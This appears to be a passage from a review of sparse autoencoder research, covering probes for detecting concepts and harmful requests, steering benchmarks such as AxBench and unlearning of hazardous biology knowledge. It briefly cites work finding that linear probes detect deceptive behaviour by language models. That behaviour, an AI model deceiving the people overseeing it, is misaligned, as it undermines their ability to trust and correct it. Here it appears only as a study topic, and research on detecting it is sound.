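| Condition | What the team varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 examples for training and validation |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data |
| Wrong labels | Between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts |

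The baselines won under ordinary conditions, as expected, and the SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in the harder conditions. The SAE probes occasionally beat the baselines on individual datasets, and did so on 2.2% of datasets in the comparison the team later used for pooling. The core results also held on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

Some details of the design favoured one side or the other. Adding several SAE probes to the quiver makes it more likely that one will get a lucky validation score and displace a better baseline, as on dataset C. The team acknowledged this, but the best SAE probes also trailed the baselines in a direct comparison. The team used test scores from the ordinary condition to choose the autoencoder and k for the harder conditions, which favoured the autoencoders. Layer 20, however, was the layer where the baselines did best.

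### Texts of a new kind

Interpretable latents seemed most likely to help under covariate shift, because a linear probe might rely on an incidental pattern in the training texts, whereas a latent for the right concept should carry over to new ones. But in the "living room" task, one latent separated English texts that contained the phrase from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.99, and its AUC dropped to 0.64, not far from guessing, when the team translated the test texts into French.

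The team had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation and didn't fire on the French one at all, so it detected the English words rather than the idea of a living room. In the team's first experiments, a latent for "control group" had a perfect AUC in English but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations, and the baselines clearly beat SAE probes on translated text. The team attributed this to Gemma Scope's training data, which were mostly English.

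The team also considered whether SAE probes generalised poorly because they had picked up latents that matched the labels by coincidence. Pruning latents from the probes helped them generalise, but the improvement was small compared with the drop in performance between familiar and shifted texts. The team concluded that coincidences were not the main cause and that many of the latents themselves did not generalise. This agrees with the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in some well-described latents.

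The latents that detected concepts well were not always what their labels suggested. For each dataset, the team tested 128 latents one at a time and asked GPT-4o to describe the best one. The best latent for whether a historical figure was male fired on references to women, which is a sensible way to do the task. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". For headlines from the Obama years, the best latent had an AUC of 0.78 and seemed to fire on strings of numbers and mathematical notation. The Italian latent's description appears to be wrong, while the headline latent probably relies on an accident of the dataset. One-latent probing, which SAEBench also uses, would give both latents credit.

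### Early gains that stronger baselines removed

The project's first results favoured autoencoders. In a two-week sprint on about 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels found that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of cases across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 examples. When they flipped 30% of the labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. At that point they concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools.

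Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describe how these gains disappeared. On very noisy datasets, they had been taking the best test score among the methods. When they chose the method by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

Pooling looked more promising. The team tried it on 60 randomly chosen datasets with 128 latents, taking each latent's highest value across the text. Against baselines that saw only the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes could now use the whole text and the baselines could not. The team therefore built a probe that pools over tokens in its own way. It learns two vectors, q and v:

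```
weight of token t = softmax over tokens of (x_t · q)
score of the text = sum over tokens of (weight of token t) × (x_t · v)
```

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t. The vector q determines which tokens count, and v determines what the probe measures on them. Softmax turns the dot products of q with each x_t into positive weights that add up to one. In the two-token example above, let v be the "a date" direction and q be four times that direction. The dot products with q are 0 for the French token and 4 for the date token, so the date token gets about 98% of the weight and the text scores about 0.98. A prompt without a date would score 0. This probe recovers the date that the pooled entries had lost, without an autoencoder.

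The team then used validation scores to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. That is still above 2.2%, so pooled latents may help on a few tasks, but the better baseline removed more than half of the apparent gain. Kantamneni and colleagues thought that weak baselines might also explain the advantage that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported, or that Anthropic's single dataset might be one of the few on which SAE probes win. They could not check the second possibility without access to the dataset.

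The team was also impressed by how readily latents exposed mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets. But then Nanda, the senior author, suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over general text and reading what it responded to. This also worked, but took more effort. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted autoencoders to win. Their experience suggests being cautious about a reported advantage over probes until someone has put as much work into the probes as into the autoencoder.

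### Newer designs brought little improvement

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the frontier is a good measure of progress. If lower reconstruction error at the same L0 means that an autoencoder has found better concepts, newer designs should make better probes. The team took autoencoders of eight designs, released between October 2023 and December 2024, from the SAEBench collection. All had about 16,000 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each design, the team averaged the test AUC of 16-latent probes over the datasets and kept the result from the best L0.

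Newer sparse autoencoder designs tended to score slightly higher, but the scores varied much more than they rose, and the trend was not statistically significant. There may have been a slight improvement under the harder conditions. Reconstruction had clearly improved over the same period, but little of that progress carried over to this task. A small benefit is still possible, because large differences between datasets could hide a small difference between designs.

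Karvonen and colleagues similarly found with SAEBench that gains on proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Kantamneni and Engels suggested training autoencoders with a loss that rewards more interpretable latents or performance on practical tasks, even if reconstruction at a given sparsity gets slightly worse.

Their own results on dictionary size fit this advice. Sparse probes performed worse on autoencoders with a low L0, so a denser autoencoder may be better for building a detector. Width made little difference, although the first round of experiments had favoured the widest dictionary available.

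### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published an experiment that studied a single task in more depth, detecting prompts that ask the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to do something harmful. The label depended on what the user wanted, not on the model's reply, so a prompt counted as harmful even if it got past the model's safeguards.

The team had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in a separate shifted set. The shifted set came from different collections of prompts. It included harmful requests disguised in ways not used in training and harmless prompts that looked harmful. A classifier that had learned to react to alarming words, or to the style of the training prompts, would do badly on it.

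The linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on validation and above 0.999 on the shifted set. These scores surprised the team, and they left the autoencoders almost no room to do better. Whether or not autoencoders prove useful, a probe on one layer takes little compute and could help to monitor what users ask for.

Single latents performed poorly, and a one-latent probe from the original Gemma Scope autoencoders couldn't even fit the training prompts. The team suspected that the autoencoders' training data was the cause. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for chat models were trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary web text formatted as user prompts and included none of the model's own replies. So the team continued training the existing autoencoders on real chat data, and also trained new ones from scratch on chat data only.

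Both approaches helped about equally and closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. In some cases the best single latent from a fine-tuned autoencoder came close to the probe on the shifted set. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning, to make room for concepts specific to chat, made no significant difference to probing, and neither did mixing the probe's training prompts into the fine-tuning data. The authors warned that the experiment may be too noisy to show small effects.

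Probes with more latents did better. From about five latents upwards, they largely closed the gap, and with about 20 they fitted the training prompts and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind. But their performance dropped more on the shifted set than the linear probe's did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The results were similar whether the team chose latents by difference in average activation or by a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero.

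Another experiment removed the limit on the number of latents. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activation, which combines everything that any active latent contributes. The table shows how much AUC this probe lost compared with a probe on the original activation:

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
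| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on familiar prompts are negligible, but the 0.048 loss on the shifted set is large for a probe that was nearly perfect. On that set, the linear probe scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs, compared with about one in 20 for the probe on Gemma Scope's copy. Fine-tuning reduced the second rate to about one in 25. The autoencoder had therefore dropped information that mattered little on the training prompts but a good deal on unfamiliar ones.

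The autoencoders probably made the linear probe look better than it would have on its own. Before the main experiment, the team used autoencoder latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts and removed them, which also stopped the probe from learning them. The team thought that other methods might have found the same differences.

Pooling, the source of Anthropic's advantage, helped only slightly here. Taking the highest value over the whole prompt worked about as well as probing the marker that ends the user's turn. The authors suspected that the model gathers its information about the request at that marker, whereas in the biology task the information may be spread across the prompt.

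### Results from other groups

Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. Detecting deception is another task with practical value, and Apollo is independent of the other teams. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so those two studies are less independent than they appear. Both also used Gemma Scope, so a flaw specific to those autoencoders would affect both, although the replication on Llama makes it less likely that such a flaw fully explains the results.

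Other researchers, however, reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over tokens, reduced each latent to on or off, and trained the classifier on all latents instead of a chosen few. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that the baselines again saw only a single token. They also tried reducing latents to on or off and found no significant benefit. They did not rule out that further tuning could put SAE probes ahead, but argued that the baselines should then be tuned just as much.

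Research on image models has been more favourable. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) reported strong potential for improving interpretability, generalisation and control in vision models. Autoencoders for language models had disappointed on generalisation, so this weakness may not extend to every kind of model. But success with images doesn't establish that latents would beat a strong probe on text. For language models, *SAE Probes Benchmark* packages the tasks used by Kantamneni and colleagues as a Python library, so anyone can now repeat their test on a new autoencoder. Chanin's 2026 audit found this version of sparse probing the most dependable of the tests it examined.

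### Should a perfect autoencoder win?

The comparison was fair in its use of labels. Although SAEs are trained without them, the SAE probes had the same labels as the linear probes and used them to select and weight latents. But they could select only from the latents in the dictionary, which has to cover everything in the training text, and nothing in its training favours the concept that a particular user wants. This is a good reason to expect SAE probes to lose when labels are plentiful. The results in the harder conditions are more informative, because the dictionary was supposed to make up for poor labels there and did not.

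A more serious objection is that an autoencoder might find all of the model's features and still lose to a linear probe. Suppose a model has no single feature for harmful requests, but has 40 features for different kinds of harm, each covering an equal share of the harmful prompts. A perfect autoencoder has a latent for each. An SAE probe limited to 16 latents will catch 40% of the harmful prompts and give the other 60% the same score as harmless ones, so its AUC will be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A linear probe can add up all 40 directions and get an AUC close to 1. In this example, the SAE probe's low score comes from the 16-latent limit.

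A reader raised this objection in a comment on the *Takeaways* post and added that the model may not represent some of the tasks linearly at all. It seems unlikely, for instance, that a model has a dedicated direction for whether one half of a prompt follows from the other. A linear probe can still do moderately well on such a task by combining many weakly related features. The reader also thought it unfair to test every task at layer 20, since the model may represent some concepts cleanly only at other layers, and this would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than it would hurt the baselines. The reply was that this is true in principle but would probably make little difference. Testing each method at several layers would show whether it does.

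DeepMind's team had similar doubts after its experiment, and wrote that it was now much less sure whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat linear probes on shifted data. Its authors offered several explanations for their result:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
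- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The last of these undermines the original argument for SAE probes. If all the French texts in a small training set happen to be about food, a latent for food predicts the labels as well as a latent for French does. Sparsity limits how many latents the probe can use but doesn't help it choose between these two. A person reading the latent descriptions could remove the one for food, but Smith and colleagues had already done something similar when they cleaned their data, and that helped the linear probe as well.

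Their experiments can separate some of these explanations. The probe on the autoencoder's copy could use every latent, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain its loss of 0.048 on the shifted set. The loss suggests that the copy is missing information or distorts it. The gain from chat fine-tuning also suggests that part of the problem is how people trained these autoencoders. Better ones might do better, though the results don't show that they would close the whole gap. About 20 latents were enough to fit the training prompts. Harmful intent may be a fairly simple concept, or the training prompts may have contained easier cues that the shifted set lacked.

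Kantamneni and colleagues accepted that probing is a proxy, and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might have only a slight advantage over a linear probe. They suggested testing this on models whose features researchers know, such as those trained on board games. If a dictionary made from the known features gave no advantage with scarce or noisy labels, doing worse than a linear probe would be little evidence that an autoencoder is poor. Until someone runs that test, the results are better evidence about how to detect a concept than about whether latents match the model's own features, which remains open. A person who has labelled examples of a concept should start with a linear probe, and pool over tokens if the evidence may be spread through the text.

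The same comment thread discussed uses where probes cannot compete with autoencoders. Nobody can train a probe for a concept they have not thought of, but an autoencoder may find a latent for it. The commenter thought the main purpose of autoencoders was this kind of discovery, including tracing how a model computes its answers, and saw little reason for people who use them that way to change their minds. The respondent agreed that the results matter little to someone who wants only unsupervised discovery, but added that autoencoders may capture the model's own categories and still miss the ones people care about, which would make them much less useful in practice. The respondent called for practical tasks that depend on discovery, so that researchers could also test that use against baselines.

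## Steering and unlearning: sparse autoencoders against prompting and simple vectors

Steering changes a model's activations, while a detector only reads them. A latent that reliably controlled what a model writes would therefore be useful even if a linear probe detected the same concept better. In January 2025, a Stanford team tested steering on hundreds of concepts and found that latents worked far worse than a written instruction in the prompt. Later papers attribute this result to the descriptions of the latents or to the way the team picked them.

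### From a latent to an edit

To steer with a latent, researchers run text through the model, stop at the layer on which they trained the autoencoder, and encode the activation vector x. They set one latent to a chosen value α (called clamping), decode the altered list, and add back the reconstruction error, which is the part of x that the autoencoder failed to copy:

```
e  = x − x̂
x′ = (copy decoded with latent f set to α) + e
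   = x + (α − h_f) × d_f
```

Here h_f is the latent's original activation and d_f is its direction. Without e, every edit would also delete whatever the autoencoder had missed.

In the invented three-dimensional model, a token in a date in a French article has the activation (−0.8, 2, −0.6), and the autoencoder's copy is (−0.72, 1.9, −0.54). Clamping the "a date" latent from 0.9 to 5 changes the copy to (−4, 1.9, −3). Adding back the error of (−0.08, 0.1, −0.06) gives (−4.08, 2, −3.06). The date feature is now about five times as strong as before, and the French text feature is still at strength 2.

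The last line of the formula shows that clamping only moves x along one direction. Many researchers therefore skip the encoder and add a multiple of the direction at every token. They set the multiple to a steering factor times the latent's highest recorded activation. Either way, the autoencoder supplies a direction, so other methods of finding directions are alternatives to it.

The simplest vector is the difference in means, the average activation over texts that contain the concept minus the average over texts that don't. Like the directions that Makelov and colleagues built for names, it requires labelled examples but no training. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, either by adjusting all its weights or by training a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA that needs less computation. Prompting requires no access to the model's weights or activations.

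### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared all of these methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. They used layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website.

For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model, which served as negative examples. This cost less than one cent per concept. The autoencoder used the latent that the concept's description belonged to. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction, placed before the user's request, that told Gemma to include the concept in its answers.

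The steering test used ten everyday instructions per concept and responses of up to 128 tokens. The team tried 14 steering factors, chose the best one for each method and concept on five of the instructions, and scored the other five. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

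```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),   or 0 if any rating is 0
```

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes some responses rated on this scale. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, so the score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, a request for sights in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing. The instruction rating was 0, which made the overall score 0. Ratings of 0, 2 and 2 also give 0, although their plain average is 1.33. This scoring rule stops a method from scoring well by repeating the concept's name, or by ignoring the concept and answering normally.

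The table gives the average scores of the main methods. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples and trains it to both detect the concept and steer with it. LoReFT, another method by some of the same researchers, trains a small edit to the model's activations.

| Method | Detection, average AUC | Steering, average (0–2) | Steering, 2B layer 10 | Steering, 2B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
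|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
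| Latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – | – | – | – |

If every successful response scored 1.5, the latents' average of 0.165 would mean that about one response in nine succeeded, compared with three in five for prompting. Prompting also scored much higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while the latents scored about the same on both.

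Latents steered better than the linear probe, which detects concepts almost perfectly, and three other methods that the table omits. The difference in means was slightly better than latents, winning on about 59% of concepts when ties count as half. Methods that use a prompt or change the model more thoroughly did much better than every single-direction method except ReFT-r1. The results are therefore evidence against steering with one direction more than against autoencoders in particular.

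Larger steering factors made the responses follow the instructions less well for every method. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which Anthropic's researchers mostly use. It averaged 0.088, about half the score for adding the direction.

The detection column should be read with more caution. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, far above the 0.695 for the described latents. The positive examples came from GPT-4o-mini and most negatives from Gemma, so a supervised method could partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. The evaluation set did include harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in another sense, but some of the supervised methods' lead may still come from this difference in source.

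### Wrong descriptions

Choosing the latent by the training labels instead of by its description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many descriptions must have pointed to a poor latent for the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the autoencoders' poor results are partly due to the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract patterns.

A wrong description hurts only the autoencoder's score. Suppose a latent for dates is described as "weddings". The other methods still learn from examples about weddings or use a prompt that mentions them, but the autoencoder steers the model towards dates, and the judge gives it 0 for the concept. The source of the concepts also helped the autoencoder, because every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. Someone with their own concept may find no latent for it.

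Better descriptions alone might not be enough, since the latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than the described ones (0.157 against 0.165).

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, build their reply on the difference between tracking a concept and influencing what the model writes next. For each latent they first list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most, by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures what happens when they amplify the latent after the neutral opening "In my experience,":

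```
P            = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability,  for the best-ranked token on the list
output score = P with the latent amplified − P without
```

If a latent for hair makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, its output score is about 0.8. The test takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. A latent at layer 8 of Gemma fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the text had just said "primary". A latent for hair at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl in a crowd with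 messy hair. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer and found that high input scores are typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Steering with latents that score high on both tends to produce words that often accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

Latents with a higher output score produced more of their listed tokens in generated text, and discarding latents at random gave no such gain. This test is somewhat circular, because the selection and the measure of success both rely on the same 20 tokens. The comparison on AxBench is more independent. These are the scores for the 9B model:

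| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, run by Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes latents competitive with supervised methods. But part of the improvement appeared before they selected any latents. At layer 31, the unselected latents scored 0.247 higher than in the original test, and selection added only 0.083. At layer 20, selection accounted for most of the gain.

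The new runs used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Arad and colleagues suggest that either could explain the higher starting point. They also averaged each rating over the test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues scored each response separately. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it can raise one. For example, if one response lacks the concept (0 for concept, 2 for the other two ratings) and another ignores the instruction (0 for instruction, 2 for the other two), both get 0 when scored separately. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. The rival methods' scores come from the original paper, so they don't include this possible increase.

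Selection also removes a concept from the autoencoder's average when its latent fails the threshold, while the published averages for the rival methods cover all 500 concepts. Selecting this way is sensible for someone who can choose which concepts to steer, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded ones.

Other selection rules also do better than activation alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that the common practice of choosing the few latents whose activations best match a behaviour is not the best choice. Latents whose directions lie close to a linear probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. One concept may be split over several latents, so steering with all of them could work better than steering with the top scorers. However, finding them this way requires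 labelled examples to train the probe.

### Interpretability scores as a guide to steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) asked whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability with SAEBench's automated procedure and its steering with AxBench's procedure, averaging both scores over 100 latents.

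The study compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which scores each pair of autoencoders +1 if the more interpretable one also steers better and −1 if it steers worse, then averages the scores. The result was 0.298, meaning the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they were unrelated. Agreement was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders (0.54 at an L0 of about 50). At an L0 of 520 and above, the coefficient was slightly negative, but too close to zero to rule out chance.

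Without selection, the steering scores averaged between 0.133 and 0.171 on the three models, close to the 0.165 that Wu and colleagues reported in AxBench. Wang and colleagues trained new autoencoders, wrote new descriptions and included a model from another company, so the weak result in AxBench was not specific to Gemma Scope or to Neuronpedia's descriptions.

They then selected latents by a new measure. It amplifies a latent after a neutral opening and records how much the probability of the likeliest next token changes, in either direction. Keeping the latents with the largest changes produced these steering scores:

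| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

For each autoencoder, the team tried subsets of several sizes and kept the one that steered best. The last row therefore describes only the best few latents in each dictionary, and its scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They are still well below the scores that prompting reached in AxBench.

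Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, with a coefficient of −0.07. But they compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection rather than the final score. If selection raises autoencoder A's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and autoencoder B's from 0.20 to 0.40, B steers better both before and after, but A has twice the percentage gain. The result shows that interpretability does not predict how much an autoencoder benefits from selection, but interpretable latents could still be better at steering afterward.

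### Labels from forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the descriptions as well as the choice of latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the users' tags, such as "baseball", as labels. They computed the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fires, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is. Then they discarded tags with too few posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs.

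They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping latents in autoencoders with 131,000 latents and an L0 of about 10. On several forums the average score was around 0.6, about level with the LoRA scores from AxBench. Prompting still scored clearly higher. They also steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results largely consistent with the published ones, so their set-up does not appear to raise scores by itself.

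Both changes seem to matter. The latents their procedure selected steered better than random ones even under the old Neuronpedia descriptions. Removing the output score reduced performance only slightly, which surprised the two researchers because the remaining procedure relied entirely on where latents fire. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found little difference between sparser and denser autoencoders. However, they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the autoencoders available for it.

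They also doubt the judge's scores. With a latent tagged "cavalry", the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken to include a hungry horse, and the judge gave 0 for the concept. With one tagged "spain", a code example contained a comment and a greeting in Spanish, and the concept rating was again 0. A small trial with Danish undergraduates suggested that people rate some responses more generously than the judge does, but it found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another. Harsh judging could explain the gap to prompting only if it lowered the scores for latents more than those for prompting.

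### Are the comparisons like for like?

Jørgensen and Hansen attribute part of the difference to tuning, and write that AxBench used a single strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the factor separately for every method and concept. The tests do differ in other ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 Neuronpedia descriptions per layer | Those whose latent passes the threshold | Forum tags that best match a latent |
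| Strengths tried per concept | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions for choosing the strength / for scoring | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 15 / 5, with repeated splits |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A GPT-4o model |
| Fine-tuning scores | Their own runs | Copied from Wu and colleagues | Copied from Wu and colleagues |

Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength using 15 instructions instead of five, which gave them a better chance of finding a good value for each latent. The LoRA score they compare against was obtained without the extra instructions, and it was measured on different concepts at different layers.

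The concepts probably matter more. Prompting also did better on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA might well have improved with the tags too, but nobody trained it on them. The gap between latents and prompting on the concept rating did mostly close with the new labels, and both methods were tested on the same concepts and instructions. That supports Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that the latents represent the concepts named in the tags.

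How concepts and latents are selected affects all of these results. The forum procedure searches a large number of pairs and keeps the 50 in which a latent and a tag fit best, so it only attempts concepts that the dictionary represents well. In AxBench, the concept is fixed first and the procedure has to find a latent for it. Using labels to choose the latent greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

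The new labels also bring back an objection from the detection tests, that the autoencoder loses its advantage of needing no labels. Once a researcher has dozens of tagged posts for a concept, they could use the same posts to compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1. A fair test would give every method the same tags, instructions, judge and tuning. Until someone runs it, the replies are good evidence that AxBench's averages understate what a dictionary's best latents can do, but weak evidence that those latents match fine-tuning.

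Whether prompting is a fair comparison depends on the purpose. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that models are trained to follow prompts, while steering is a kind of "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a product. They value steering as a check on labels. If a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, and prompting can't provide that check. Prompting is better and easier for someone who only wants the model to mention baseball. Wu and colleagues mention that users can circumvent prompts and fine-tuning, which is one reason to control a model through its internals. Their test measured how well methods add a harmless concept, so it doesn't show whether steering is harder to circumvent.

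### Removing knowledge

Steering can also suppress a concept. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology without losing other knowledge. They measured forgetting with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. SAEBench later adapted the approach as one of its metrics.

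*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) selects latents that fire often on hazardous biology texts and rarely on harmless ones, then clamps each selected latent to a negative value whenever it fires. Setting the latent to zero was ineffective. Zeroing removes only what that latent adds, and it possibly failed because other latents, or the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses, still carry the information. A negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

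Farrell and colleagues found that clamping a single biology latent could remove the model's ability to answer some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. To cover more topics, they had to clamp several latents at once, and the side effects grew. They compared this approach with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an existing method that fine-tunes the model, and tuned that baseline by training RMU models with different settings. Clamping several latents produced side effects similar to RMU's or larger, and they concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve.

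The 2025 paper addresses the second of these and reports that a changed clamping rule preserves harmless knowledge better than both the original procedure and RMU. If that holds up, the earlier failure was partly due to how researchers used the latents. Multiple-choice questions are also a limited test of forgetting, because a model may pick the wrong answer and still be able to produce the information when asked differently.

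### Blocking regular expressions

The best-known positive result is on a narrower task, stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it produces code. Wu and colleagues, who otherwise describe the evidence on steering with latents as mixed, credit a 2024 study by Karvonen and others with Pareto-optimal performance on this task. That is, no other method in the comparison gave better control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities. The strength of this result depends on which methods were compared, especially whether they included a carefully written prompt and a simple vector with equal tuning.

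The task differs from AxBench in two ways that could favour a latent. Regular expressions are easy to recognise, so researchers can check that a latent tracks them and that the model has stopped writing them, without relying on a doubtful description or a language model as judge. The aim is also to remove something, so an edit can act only where the latent fires, as in the biology experiments, and leave the rest of the code alone, whereas AxBench required steering unrelated text towards a concept. One success here is a reason to try latents on similar tasks, and it is compatible with their poor average over 500 arbitrary concepts.

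## Reports of use in audits and data analysis

The detection and steering tests began with a concept that someone had already named, such as harmful requests or baseball. People investigating why a model misbehaves, or what a large collection of text contains, often have no particular concept in mind. A better test for this work is whether an autoencoder finds things that nobody thought to look for. Several groups have reported such findings, but not all of them tried another method on the same problem.

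### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In detection, steering and unlearning, a person supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the person supplies a question, such as which headlines attract clicks, and the method has to find the concept. That concept may be familiar, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

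They note that the best-known negative results all concern known concepts, including the 113 probing datasets, AxBench and the attempt to remove biology knowledge. The two main successes they cite concern unknown concepts. These are the generation of hypotheses about text and a 2025 study by Lindsey and others of how a language model produces its answers, which used close relatives of sparse autoencoders. In one example from that study, the model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Experiments that altered the model's internal state supported the view that it had planned the rhyme.

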